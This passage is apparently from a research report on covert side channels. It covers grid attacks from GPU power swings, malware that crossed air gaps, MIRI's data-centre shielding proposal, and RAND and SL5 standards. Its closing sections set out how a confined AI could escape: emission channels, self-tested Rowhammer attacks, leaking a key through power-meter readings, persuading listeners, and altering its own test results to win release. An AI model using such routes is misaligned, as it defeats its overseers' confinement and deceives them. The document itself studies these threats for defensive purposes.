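A smaller number of GPUs might have some effect. In the model grid, one generator's stabiliser reached its limit with a swing of about 5 megawatts, which would take at least 7,500 H100s. Reaching that limit does not by itself cause a power cut, and a real grid may respond differently. Bit2Watt needs fewer GPUs only because they make up a large part of the load on a small network.

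Swings can also occur without an attacker. In another simulation by Alexakis and colleagues, three large, unrelated training jobs used 40% of a data centre's power and repeatedly became synchronised. The total load varied by 29% of its average, compared with 12% when many jobs were spread evenly across different frequencies. A program that controlled one very large training job would not need to rent anything, because that job already synchronises most of a data centre's GPUs.

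Someone who can only send queries to an AI service has less control. *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (2026) lists queries that make a system search more documents or write longer answers. Such queries can raise energy use over minutes or hours, but the hardware limits peak power.

### Monitoring and grid rules

Data centres often measure power too slowly to detect an attack. Ji and colleagues found that a typical rack meter takes one reading a second. Following an oscillation requires at least two readings per cycle, so the meter would miss a 1 Hz swing as well as a 5,000 Hz one. Fast sensors on the power lines detected the Bit2Watt attack much better than routine monitoring did.

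Alexakis and colleagues propose working out how much each job contributes to the total swing and delaying some jobs so that their peaks and dips cancel. In their test with the simulated Saudi grid, this reduced the typical variation in demand from 199 to 31 megawatts. The operator must be able to pause customers' jobs, and some training would run more slowly. The method reduces the swing whether it comes from an attack or from inefficient training, but it cannot distinguish between the two.

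Choukse and colleagues suggest automatic monitoring as a last resort, which first slows the GPUs and then disconnects some of them. A large disconnection can also disturb the grid. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, reports that data centres cut their demand on PJM, a large US regional grid, by 3 gigawatts within seconds in 2026. This drop was not an oscillation or an attack.

Grid authorities have begun to require more information and control. NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, issued an alert in May 2026 after observing sudden drops in load and significant oscillations (NERC, *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) explains that grid companies should collect technical data from computing sites, including how quickly their demand can change.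 *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals on computing loads to the federal energy regulator in November.

### Damaging a processor through its voltage supply

Damaging a processor directly has required much deeper access than a customer normally has. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) permanently destroyed two server processors using software alone. They needed full administrator rights and a server with a poorly protected management controller, a separate chip that lets operators manage the server remotely. On the board they studied, an administrator could send commands to this chip without a further password, and the chip could change the processor's supply voltage. They raised the voltage to about 2.84 volts, almost twice the specified maximum of 1.52, and the server never started again. Lowering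 the voltage instead caused calculation errors, which revealed an encryption key in 66 of 253 attempts. Supermicro, which made the board, told them that its next generation of boards blocks the attack by checking the controller's software and filtering voltage commands.

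## What malware on isolated networks has used in practice

Spies have been getting malware onto isolated networks since the mid-2000s, and their methods have little in common with the laboratory work. In the documented cases, the malware usually arrived on a USB drive, and the data left the same way, as far as investigators could trace it. No public investigation has confirmed that an attacker got data out using radio, sound, heat or a magnetic field from an unmodified computer.

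### Agent.btz

In October 2008, NSA analysts noticed unexplained traffic on the US military's classified networks. A worm called Agent.btz was trying to contact an outside computer for instructions on which files to take and how to send them. According to *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), the worm had infected one network for secret material and another for top-secret intelligence. Both networks are normally separate from the internet.

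Agent.btz copied itself onto any USB drive plugged into an infected computer, and from the drive onto the next computer. Accounts differ on how the first copy got in. William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, which somebody inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Nakashima's sources thought it more likely that somebody had used a drive at an internet cafe in Afghanistan and then in a classified machine. In another version, which Kaspersky could not verify, somebody left the drive in a car park. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the first one.

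Agent.btz could send data out directly if the infected computer had an internet connection. Otherwise, Kaspersky found, the worm saved a file on the USB drive with details of the computer and a log of its own activity, and the next infected computer copied that file. A later spying operation, Red October, searched USB drives for these files, apparently to collect what Agent.btz had left behind.

It is unclear whether any secrets were leaked. *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010) quotes Lynn calling the incident "a significant compromise" of classified networks. But officials told Nakashima that they had no evidence that the worm had contacted its controllers or sent them secret documents. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) notes that the classified networks had very few connections to the internet, and that a security company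 had rated the worm's family as very low risk in 2007. The military still needed almost 14 months to remove the worm, and banned USB drives from November 2008 to February 2010.

### Stuxnet and Fanny

The makers of Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, wanted to damage equipment. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes Stuxnet's goal as reprogramming the small industrial computers that run machinery, while hiding the changes from the machinery's operators. The machinery was a set of uranium-enrichment centrifuges in Iran.

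Stuxnet could enter an isolated computer from a USB drive through a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. According to the security company ESET (2021), the code on the drive ran without any action by the user. Infected computers could then update each other, so a new version could spread through the network even if most of its computers had no internet connection.

Stuxnet is the best-known case of software on an isolated network causing physical damage. It damaged machinery that the computers already controlled, so its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant but didn't need to use an emission channel or cause memory faults.

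Fanny, a worm publicly disclosed in 2015, used the same Windows flaw before Stuxnet did. It created a hidden storage area on a USB drive, where it recorded details of isolated computers. The attackers could put commands in the same area, and the worm ran them when the drive returned to the isolated network.

### GoldenJackal

The most recent well-documented case comes from a later ESET investigation of GoldenJackal, an espionage group that investigators have not tied to any country. The group attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. Between May 2022 and March 2024 it used a new set of tools against a government organisation in the European Union.

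The 2019 attack began with an infected computer that had internet access. When somebody plugged in a USB drive, the malware copied itself onto it, probably disguised as a folder so that a user would open it on the isolated computer. Once running there, it saved a description of that computer, including its users and installed programs, to the drive. When somebody plugged the drive back into the connected computer, that computer sent the description to the attackers' server and received programs in return. The next time the drive was plugged into the isolated computer, those programs ran without further action by the user.

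The attackers therefore had a two-way link, but its speed depended on how often staff carried the drive. An order and its reply each needed a trip.

Parts of this account are inference. ESET could not find out how the connected computer became infected. On that computer it found a tool that took files from the USB drive and sent them to the attackers. Another program must have copied the files from the isolated computer to the drive, but ESET never found it.

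### ESET's comparison

In its 2021 study, ESET counted 17 frameworks (sets of malware components that work together) built to communicate with isolated computers. They span about 15 years, and four of them emerged in the first half of 2020. All 17 ran on Windows and were used for espionage, and at least one was also used for sabotage. Every framework used a USB drive to get onto an isolated computer. More than three quarters got onto the computer or spread inside the network through malicious shortcut files or autorun, a Windows feature that automatically started programs on a drive.

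Most of the frameworks relied on an infected computer with internet access, as GoldenJackal did. Less often, someone on site prepared the drive and collected the data. About half of the frameworks could only send data out, and most of the others accepted only a few simple commands.

ESET found no actual or suspected use of an emission channel in any of them. GoldenJackal's tools were discovered later and would bring the total to at least 18, but no newer count is known.

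The evidence is stronger for how malware got in than for how data got out. ESET says in its main findings that all 17 frameworks used USB drives as the route in both directions, but in its detailed discussion it writes "practically all". The difference matters for malware such as Ramsay, which ESET reported in 2020. Ramsay collected stolen documents in a hidden folder for later removal, but according to Schneier's *Ramsay Malware*, ESET could not determine how the attackers retrieved them.

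| Malware | Way in | Way out | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent.btz | USB drive | USB drive or internet | Whether any secrets escaped |
| Stuxnet | USB drive | Data theft was not the main aim | None about the use of USB drives |
| Fanny | USB drive | USB drive | How much data it collected |
| GoldenJackal, 2019 | USB drive | USB drive | ESET did not find the program that copied files to the drive |
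| Ramsay | Probably infected programs on USB drives | Unknown | How the attackers retrieved the documents |

### The badBIOS claim

The best-known report of an emission channel in real use came from Dragos Ruiu, a security consultant. bit-tech's *BadBIOS malware claimed to defeat air-gaps* (2013) describes his claim that malware he had studied for three years let infected computers communicate by high-pitched sound through their loudspeakers and microphones, even with their network hardware removed or switched off. Ruiu called the malware badBIOS because he believed it infected the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer.

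Nobody has confirmed the claim. According to SideChannel's *USB based malware raises suspicions of hostile attacks in air gapped environments*, Ruiu did not share evidence that would have let antivirus companies catalogue the malware, and many researchers doubted his account.

Hanspach and Goetz sent data between laptops by near-ultrasonic sound, and supporters of the badBIOS claim could cite this experiment. It makes communication between infected computers plausible, but it is not evidence that badBIOS existed. Some press reports said the malware spread by sound, but the experiment does not support this, because a clean computer has no program that would turn sounds from its microphone into code and run it.

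### Radio implants and Rowhammer

Intelligence agencies have used radio to cross air gaps, but with added hardware rather than software alone. A leaked NSA catalogue that became public in 2013 lists Cottonmouth, a USB device with a hidden radio transmitter and receiver for two-way communication with software on an isolated computer. Somebody has to get the device into the building and plug it in. A document that the NSA partly declassified in 1999 also uses the name TEAPOT for the study and control of emissions that an attacker deliberately provokes. This shows that the agency took such emissions seriously, but not that anyone had used them in an attack.

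There is no known confirmed use of Rowhammer outside research either, but the evidence of absence is weaker than for emission channels. ESET compared tools for crossing air gaps, whereas an attacker would be more likely to use Rowhammer to gain extra rights on a computer already running their code. There is no known comparable survey of such attacks. Attackers can gain the same rights through ordinary software flaws, without searching for weak memory cells.

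### Why investigators have not found emission channels

One explanation is that attackers can get data out more easily on a USB drive. A drive that carries one gigabyte out of a building once a day averages about 93,000 bits per second, which is close to the 100,000 that BitJabber sent through a concrete wall and 93 times RAMBO's rate at 3 metres. The attackers also don't need an antenna in the next room, because an employee unknowingly carries the drive to the attackers' computer.

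In the cases ESET studied, attackers used USB drives both to get malware in and to get data out. An emission channel would be more useful if the malware arrived through a supplier or the site banned USB drives after the infection. It might also suit an attacker who needed only a password or an encryption key and could not wait for the next drive.

The other explanation is that investigators would rarely detect an emission channel. ESET finds new malware largely through reports from computers that run its products, and isolated computers do not send these reports. Several of the 17 frameworks had been active for years before anyone exposed them, and ESET first described GoldenJackal's 2019 tools about five years after the attack. The NSA caught Agent.btz because the worm sent messages over a network that analysts were monitoring, where a signal sent through a fan or memory bus would not have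 appeared.

Malware that uses USB drives is also easier to find, because it usually passes through a computer with internet access, where security software may report it. Malware that sends its data to a radio receiver outside the building need never touch such a computer. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share *p* of all air-gap frameworks uses an emission channel, and investigators are equally likely to discover each framework. The chance that 17 discovered frameworks include none with an emission channel is:

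(1 − p)^17

If *p* is 16%, this chance is about 5%, so a much larger share would be hard to reconcile with ESET's findings. But if investigators are only a tenth as likely to discover frameworks with emission channels as others, the same findings are compatible with a share of up to about 66%. The true limits are even less certain, because the 17 frameworks are not a random sample. Some are related, such as Flame and Gauss, and how Ramsay gets data out is unknown.

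An emission channel hides the transmission, but the program that controls it stays on the isolated computer, which weakens the argument from poor detection. Anyone who examines that computer could find code that, for example, changes the fan speed in a pattern based on stolen data. Investigators had copies of most of the 17 frameworks, and ESET reports no such code.

Leaked documents provide a more direct test because they can describe tools that nobody has detected. Three of the frameworks ESET studied come from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents that describe them as in use between 2013 and 2016. ESET had no copies of these three from real attacks. The three frameworks also relied on USB drives, so a well-equipped agency chose the same method as the attackers whose malware investigators had found. This favours the first explanation, although the documents cover one agency over a few years.

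The most useful new evidence would come from compromised computers at sites that allow no removable drives. If investigators examined many of them, including their firmware, and found that attackers had got the data out through a supplier, an insider or a forgotten network connection, the case that attackers use easier routes than emission channels would be much stronger. Code for an emission channel on even one of these computers would show that somebody had prepared to use it. To confirm that they had used it, investigators would also need a recording of the signal that matched the program's activity, or a receiver containing the stolen data. Few sites are likely to have such recordings, because they would have to monitor radio, sound and magnetic fields before they knew of an attack.

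## A proposal to limit covert signals from an AI data centre

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US AI safety organisation, has outlined a way to shield an AI data centre, jam any covert signals that remain and listen for them. The proposal, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It addresses a harder problem than confining a program, because the data centre's owner is under suspicion.

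### An inspector and an owner who may cheat

The proposal concerns a future international agreement on AI, in which governments might promise, for instance, to run only approved models or to declare every training run. An inspector would check that they kept these promises using network taps, devices that intercept the traffic on the optical cables between the AI chips and their users, or between servers. The taps work only if nearly all the data passes through them, so MIRI surveyed the other ways the data centre's owner could get data in or out.

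MIRI assumes the owner has a state's resources and can hide transmitters inside servers where even a trained inspector might not find them. An attacker who can only run software on unmodified hardware is much weaker.

The proposal also assumes that the owner is a "covert adversary", a cryptographer's term for someone who cheats only when the risk of detection is low. The owner loses if the inspector detects cheating once, whereas someone guarding a secret usually loses after one successful break-in. The inspector can therefore keep adding ways to detect cheating.

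### A cap instead of a complete barrier

In 1973 Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting its rate. MIRI takes the same approach and would let a few thousand bits per second escape. It calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters would take over three years to send at 5,000 bits per second. With eight bits for each parameter, the time is:

70,000,000,000 × 8 / 5,000 = 112,000,000 seconds, or about 3.5 years

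Smuggling an undeclared model into the data centre would take just as long. The cap would also prevent the usual kind of training across separate groups of machines, because the groups would have to exchange far more data in each round than the cap allows. MIRI thinks secretly running a model across several groups would be barely practical, especially if the inspector regularly wiped the machines' memory.

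The three-year figure applies to one shielded area. MIRI's example design puts eight racks in each area, and a large data centre would have many such areas. An owner who could send a different part of the model from each of 100 areas, at 5,000 bits per second per area, could get the whole model out in 13 days. To prevent this, the inspector would need a second barrier around the building or a much lower cap for each area. MIRI treats the building as an outer perimeter, but its example design is for the eight-rack areas.

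### The arithmetic of shielding and jamming

MIRI uses the Shannon–Hartley formula to work out how weak a covert signal has to be:

C ≤ B · log₂(1 + a · S / J)

As before, C is the capacity and B is the bandwidth. S is the strongest signal the owner can send without being detected, a is the fraction of its power that gets through the shielding, and J is the power of the jamming, which is noise the inspector produces deliberately.

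To limit the capacity to 1% of the bandwidth, the signal-to-noise ratio must be at most:

2^0.01 − 1 ≈ 0.007, or about −22 dB

At this limit, the noise is about 144 times as strong as the signal. Limiting a 1 GHz band to 1,000 bits per second is much harder, because the capacity then has to be a millionth of the bandwidth:

2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007, or about −62 dB

The noise now has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. At 5,000 bits per second, the limit is about −55 dB.

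Good shielding can provide reductions of this size. Tests suggest that some enclosures built to NSA 94-106, a US specification for shielded rooms, weaken radio signals between 100 MHz and 10 GHz by 100 dB, to a ten-billionth of their power. AI racks are harder to enclose because they need large openings for air, power and optical cables. Almost all the leakage would come through gaps and openings, since by MIRI's figures one millimetre of steel would absorb more than 1,000 dB at the frequency of *BitJabber*, the fastest radio channel from ordinary memory. MIRI therefore proposes cheap sheet metal, with passages that turn at least two right angles, and relies on jamming for the rest of the reduction.

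The formula always multiplies the effects of shielding and jamming. This is right for a signal that comes in from outside, or passes through a metal sheet between two racks, because the shielding weakens the signal before it reaches the jammed area. But the jammer in MIRI's design is inside the enclosure, so for a receiver outside, the enclosure weakens the jamming as much as the signal and the ratio between them stays the same. Jamming alone would have to provide the −62 dB, or the shielding would have to push the signal that far below the natural noise outside. Outgoing signals are the main concern with a confined AI, so a prototype would have to test this case separately.

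### Paths out of the enclosure

MIRI sorts the possible channels by the medium that carries the signal.

| Medium | Bits per second | Hidden hardware needed for this rate | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio through air | 300,000 at point-blank range | No | Metal enclosure, jamming and listening |
| Power cables | 1,000 | No | Filters, jamming and listening |
| Power cables | Several million | Yes | Filters, jamming and listening |
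| Ultrasound in air | 180,000 at 6 m | Yes | Metal enclosure and inspection |
| Vibration in metal | 17 million through 6 cm of steel | Yes | Air between racks, soft mountings |
| Electrical signal in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands (estimate) | Yes | Grounding the water |
| Optical fibre | Millions (estimate) | Yes | New light signal at the boundary |

The figure of 1,000 bits per second over power cables comes from *PowerHammer*. MIRI also lists sound in cooling water and physical access, such as a smuggled flash drive.

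MIRI argues that the number of physical channels is finite and that an inspector can cover them all. It calls this a strong claim and asks for objections. The claim is more plausible when the channels are sorted by medium rather than by component. Researchers have used fans, disks, power supplies and screens to send signals as sound, but a barrier that stops sound in air works against all of them.

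MIRI leaves out heat and magnetic fields because low frequencies limit their data rates. This is a good argument for heat, which carried at most 8 bits per hour between two desktops. It is weaker for magnetic fields, because a hidden coil could produce them much better than a processor can. MIRI cites coils that sent 100 bits per second through a millimetre of aluminium at 2 kHz. A 2 kHz bandwidth and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise would give a theoretical capacity of about 20,000 bits per second, four times the cap. Magnetic fields fade quickly with distance, so the receiver would have to be close.

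### Filters, jamming and listening

Power cables are the hardest conductors to block because they have to carry a large current. A filter that passes the mains frequency usually also passes a band several kilohertz wide. MIRI calculates that a 10 kHz band with equal signal and noise could carry 10,000 bits per second on each cable, or 640,000 bits per second across the 64 cables for eight racks. MIRI estimates that jamming and listening on the cables could reduce the rate to tens of bits per second per cable. At 50 bits per second each, 64 cables would still carry 3,200 bits per second, which is most of a 5,000-bit cap.

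The inspector controls both the jammer and the listening sensor, so the sensor can subtract the known noise from what it receives. Ordinary radios have achieved 39 dB of suppression this way, which leaves about one part in 8,000 of the noise power. The jammer can also stop briefly while the sensor listens. A hidden transmitter might detect the pause and stop sending, but the signal it has already sent will still reach the sensor. Pausing the jammer works especially well for sound, because sound travels slowly.

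The owner must not be able to predict the noise, or a hidden receiver could subtract it too. A receiver with several antennas might also separate the signal from the jamming by direction. MIRI relies on inspections to find antennas good enough to exploit the remaining gaps.

Simple mechanical changes are enough to block other paths. Air gaps and soft mountings stop vibrations from passing between racks. Cooling water can fall through air into a transparent tank, which interrupts sound in the water and reveals any cable hidden in the pipe. For optical fibre, the inspector's equipment can convert the incoming light to an electrical signal and send it on as new light, so that no light from the owner's equipment leaves the enclosure. MIRI also suggests a tempered glass plate under each rack, which would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel.

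### Inspection and cost

Guards, cameras and surprise visits have to protect all this equipment from tampering. Inspectors would also open some servers, X-ray parts and take a few machines away to dismantle completely. If a fraction p of the machines contains hidden hardware and inspectors check n at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a rigged machine when they check it. Even then, a sample of ten racks gives a 95% chance of detection only if about a quarter of the racks are rigged. If 1% are, the chance is less than 10%. MIRI is unsure whether inspectors or the owner would have the advantage. It expects complete teardowns to deter cheating because the owner cannot know what the inspectors will miss.

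The parts for eight racks would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000. At $4 million per rack, that is 0.1% to 0.5% of the hardware's price, which is the basis for MIRI's headline figure of less than 1%. The estimate excludes guards and inspections. Destroying ten racks would cost about $40 million each time. A cluster used for training would also need hundreds of optical converters if the inspector chose to block hidden signals in the fibre, and MIRI says only that these would cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price. The price of power filters is also uncertain, because manufacturers mostly make them to order.

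The proposal came from three weeks of research, and nobody has reported building the complete system. MIRI recommends that countries build a prototype and have experts attack it before relying on the design.

### What existing standards require

Governments already build shielded rooms for secret work, and two documents apply similar rules to AI models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five security levels for protecting weights from theft. At the fourth level, hardware limits all outgoing network traffic in a year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%. The machines have no speakers, cameras or Wi-Fi, do not share a room with untrusted devices, and cannot be near thin walls or visible through windows. The fifth level requires protection as strong as that for top-secret intelligence. One option at this level is a completely isolated network, from which at most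 50 gigabytes of data may leave each month.

For a 70-gigabyte model, the 5% limit averages about 890 bits per second. MIRI's limit of 5,000 bits per second would let out about 28% of the same model in a year. RAND's limit covers approved connections, while MIRI's covers unapproved paths, such as a radio signal from the memory, which a slow network cable does not limit. A site protecting its weights therefore needs both limits and has to add the two rates together. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether limiting output was useful or practical.

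The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies and security specialists, has since begun to turn the fifth level into detailed requirements. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), uses the US rules for rooms that hold sensitive intelligence. It requires secure areas to have radio shielding, soundproofing and filtered power, and bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Machines that hold the weights must go in racks shielded to NSA 94-106, and hardware must limit the data that leaves them.

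The draft does not yet specify how much the racks must weaken a signal or how low the data limit should be. It also leaves open whether a company can credibly certify its own rooms. MIRI's calculations could help set the two figures, although its design would replace most of the expensive shielding with jamming.

Other work on AI data centres is also at an early stage. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends data diodes, which let data through a cable in only one direction but have no effect on radio or sound. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the US standards institute NIST has released an initial draft of its own analysis and recommendations.

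Even well-run isolated networks sometimes connect to the outside by accident. One expert told RAND that tests on classified networks detected about 300 unintended communications per year. RAND recommends placing a test program beside the weights and having it constantly try to reach the internet. This would reveal a forgotten connection, but not a radio signal.

### If the AI is the adversary

A confined AI that can only run software cannot hide a transmitter in a rack. This rules out most of the fast paths in MIRI's list and leaves mainly radio from standard parts and signals on power cables. MIRI would deal with these two first if time were short, so its most urgent measures are also the most useful against a confined AI. The operators also have more control than an outside inspector because they can choose the hardware, monitor the programs and switch the machines off.

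The cap is much less useful, because it only protects things that are very large.

| Data | Time at 5,000 bits per second |
|---|---|
| 128-bit encryption key | 0.03 seconds |
| 100-character message | 0.16 seconds |
| 4,096-bit encryption key | 0.8 seconds |
| One-megabyte program | 27 minutes |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 3.5 years |

RAND likewise reports that many experts consider side channels too slow to steal a full set of weights, but that they can leak a key that decrypts the weights or gives access to them. In a separate report, RAND notes that ideas for improving AI algorithms can also leak through low-bandwidth channels. Thiergart and colleagues say that their data limit works only if the model is much larger than the output the site needs to release.

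Lowering the cap would not solve this, because delaying a 128-bit key by a year would require a limit of about four millionths of a bit per second. Some leaks are also difficult to filter. A power filter cannot remove slow changes in a data centre's total power use, and Alexakis and colleagues detected such changes about a kilometre from a supercomputer. They did not send data this way, but even a channel carrying one bit per second could send the key in about two minutes.

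MIRI's calculation also depends on deterrence, because S is the strongest signal that an owner can send *without being detected*. An attacker who does not mind detection can transmit at full power. A state that breaks an agreement faces the consequences, but an AI system that needs to send one short message might accept being discovered afterwards. Whether the threat of shutdown would deter it depends on its goals. The operators of a confined AI should therefore calculate the cap from the strongest signal that the standard hardware can produce. That signal is much weaker than one from a hidden transmitter, but MIRI does not calculate a cap for it.

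Detecting a leak after it happens is still useful, since operators can stop the system and replace a stolen key before anyone uses it. Keeping the key away from the program is safer. Thiergart and colleagues propose storing keys in a separate part of the AI chip that the host computer cannot read, and running experiments written by an AI on different machines from those that hold its weights. The AI could still send a message of its own, and the draft does not yet include any measures specifically for misaligned AI.

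## Could a confined AI act on the world through its own hardware?

Writers on AI safety have argued since at least the early 2010s that unplugging the network cable would not reliably confine a very capable AI system, because the system could turn the computer itself into a transmitter. Yampolskiy (2011) formally set out the AI confinement problem in *Leakproofing the singularity*. In IAI's *The AI containment problem*, he gives the example of a system that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. He doubts that anyone could confine an advanced AI securely for long, but hopes precautions will buy researchers time.

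Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied "oracles", AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions. They recommend physical barriers in every case but do not think they are enough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests putting the machine inside a metal mesh so that it can't use radio to affect nearby electronics. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by James Babcock, Janos Kramar and Roman Yampolskiy, names Rowhammer and radio emissions as ways out of a container.

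After Entriken published System Bus Radio, internet forum users cited it as proof that a sealed computer still has outputs. One added that since a human had invented this method, a superintelligence might devise far more cunning ones.

For the argument to work, four things have to be true:

- Running code changes physical states that the program has no permission to change.
- These changes can carry information out of the machine.
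- Something outside receives the information and acts on it.
- The system can find a usable effect without laboratory instruments or long trial and error.

The experiments support these claims to very different degrees.

### The evolved radio

*Superintelligence* also retells an experiment in which a machine seems to have built itself a radio. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally use a capacitor to set the rate, but Layzell allowed none. His board held ten transistors connected through a grid of electronic switches. A computer set the switches, measured the output, and combined the best settings to make new ones, imitating natural selection.

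A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They used the board's copper tracks as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby PCs. These signals stayed steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. According to Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), the researchers identified the aerial only after exhaustive testing.

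This effect did not come from software alone, because the search changed how the transistors were connected, and an ordinary program cannot rewire the processor it runs on. The closest equivalent would be a program with access to a reprogrammable logic chip, whose connections software can change. The circuit also only received a signal and did not decode a message or send one.

The search also depended on physical measurements. Setting the switches took less than a millisecond, the circuit had 5 milliseconds to settle, and the measurement took 2 milliseconds, so a computer could test about 450,000 circuits an hour. Simulation would not have replaced these tests, because Layzell's successful oscillators did not work when the team simulated them, even when the simulation included the stray capacitance expected in the real circuits. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed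 the frequency by as much as 30%, and some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

Bird and Layzell conclude that it is practically impossible to discover a new kind of sensor in simulation, because the programmer must decide in advance which physical influences to include. The evolved radio shows that a blind search can find effects its designers did not expect, but only if it can run its tests on real hardware.

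### What code can change, and what gets out

Rowhammer is the clearest evidence that code can change data it has no permission to change, and several independent groups have confirmed it on main memory. *TFL* (2026), a paper on bit flips in language models, says existing defences provide only partial protection.

Emission channels are different because the program usually breaks no rule. Operating systems control access to files, memory and devices, but not how much radio energy the memory bus emits, so an operator who checks only permissions will see nothing wrong.

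There is also strong evidence that information can get out, at least in small amounts over a few metres. It comes mostly from single computers in offices and laboratories. A data centre is noisier, but a large AI system also runs on far more machines. If 10,000 computers sent the same radio pattern from one building, a distant receiver could get up to about 10,000 times the power of one computer, enough in open air for 100 times the range. Metal racks, walls and other machines would weaken the combined signal a lot, and there is no known measurement of it.

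*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) suggests that an AI could also send a message by varying its own power use. In one forum discussion, a sceptic replied that filters inside the computer would block fast signals on the power line, and that the power company's records would reveal only a few bits a month. PowerHammer has since contradicted the claim about filters, but the sceptic was right that other equipment drowns out much of the signal.

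The estimate for the power company's records also looks too low. If a meter records consumption every 15 minutes and the system can make each reading high or low, the system can send 96 bits a day, enough for a 128-bit key in 32 hours. But even with better meters, the sceptic's other point still holds that nobody would be looking for a message in those records.

### A receiver or a connection

In nearly all the emission experiments, the researchers supplied a receiver that was ready to decode the signal. A confined AI cannot supply one. The room may contain phones, laptops and Wi-Fi equipment, but an ordinary Wi-Fi device ignores anything that does not follow the Wi-Fi protocol. The signals in AIR-FI, which were about 1 kHz wide compared with at least 20 MHz for a standard Wi-Fi channel, would be noise to such a device.

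An accomplice, either a person or another AI system, could prepare a receiver if it had access to a suitable sensor and knew what to listen for. The confined AI and the accomplice would have to agree on a code beforehand or guess the same one. If they had already been able to communicate, the confinement would have failed before this channel was used.

People are the only receivers in these experiments that need no preparation. Anyone sitting beside an AM radio could have heard the music that Thiele's program played. A system that produced speech this way would still have to persuade the listener to do something, though that could be easier than it sounds. In role-playing experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, played a confined AI and persuaded some volunteers to release it, using only text. But a system whose operators read its answers can already try to persuade them, so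 the radio would add little unless it reached somebody less careful.

Fault attacks need no receiver, but the machine's connections limit what they can affect. A program that takes over an isolated computer with Rowhammer controls only what is on that computer and any equipment attached to it. The program may be able to unblock a network cable if only software prevents its use, but controlling the operating system does not let it add a missing cable.

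Controlling an isolated machine can still have effects outside it. Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap does not protect the tests researchers run on an AI, the systems that monitor it, or the hardware from lasting modification. An AI that could alter its test results might persuade its developers to release it. A successful fault attack could also give the AI the administrator rights that some emission channels require, for example to control fan speed.

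### Finding an effect without a laboratory

Human researchers found most of these effects with equipment outside the target computer, such as software-defined radios, microphones and purpose-built memory testers. Phoenix also required studying one manufacturer's chips in detail.

A confined system could avoid some of this work by reading published papers, which already describe the effects. It can also use a memory module's specification, which gives the clock speed, to calculate the frequencies at which the module will emit radio waves. A language model's training text may well include such documents.

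Any program can measure timing, and those measurements can replace other instruments. GPUHammer used them to work out how graphics memory was arranged. Temperature, fan-speed and power readings show how the computer responds to a workload, and a computer with a microphone can record the sound of its own fans.

A program confined to one machine can develop fault attacks much more easily than emission channels. It can write a pattern into its own memory, hammer the neighbouring rows and read the pattern back to see whether it has changed, so it can improve its method through thousands of attempts without help. For an emission channel, it can calculate that the memory bus should emit at 2.4 GHz, but without a radio receiver it cannot measure how strong the signal is across the room. A second infected computer could report back, as in BitWhisper, but the confined program does not have one.

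Babcock and colleagues recommend that researchers not give a confined AI sensitive information, including manuals for its own hardware and software. They think this is more practical than ordinary secrecy because the researchers control everything the AI learns from. This control is harder to achieve for a model trained on much of the public internet. Babcock and colleagues also warn that a system able to run experiments might work out its surroundings for itself.

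How much observation this would take is disputed. According to Babcock and colleagues, Yudkowsky has speculated that a superintelligent mind could learn much of how the world works from very little data. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, argued that acquiring knowledge requires a lot of gradual observation. The evolved radio supports George's view for effects that depend on stray properties of particular components. Rowhammer is an intermediate case, because its general principle is published but the positions of the weak cells differ from module to module, so even a perfect theorist would have to look for them.

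### How well AI systems handle hardware flaws

Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues' *uGen* (2026) is the most informative test of whether reading and measuring are enough. They asked AI models to write working versions of known attacks that leak data through a processor's timing. One of these, Spectre, exploits the way a processor guesses which instructions it will need next. Like attacks that flip bits or send radio signals, these attacks depend on hardware behaviour that is invisible in a program's text.

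The team gave the models different kinds of help with a Spectre attack on an ARM server processor. A run counted as a success if the program recovered at least half of the secret data. The models could run their programs in every set-up, but only some set-ups included special tools for measuring the hardware.

| Set-up | Reference documents | Hardware measuring tools | Successful runs out of 10 |
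|---|---|---|---|
| One AI agent | No | Yes | 0 |
| One AI agent | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Two agents, one checking the other | Yes | No | 1 |
| Two agents, one checking the other | Yes | Yes | 7 |

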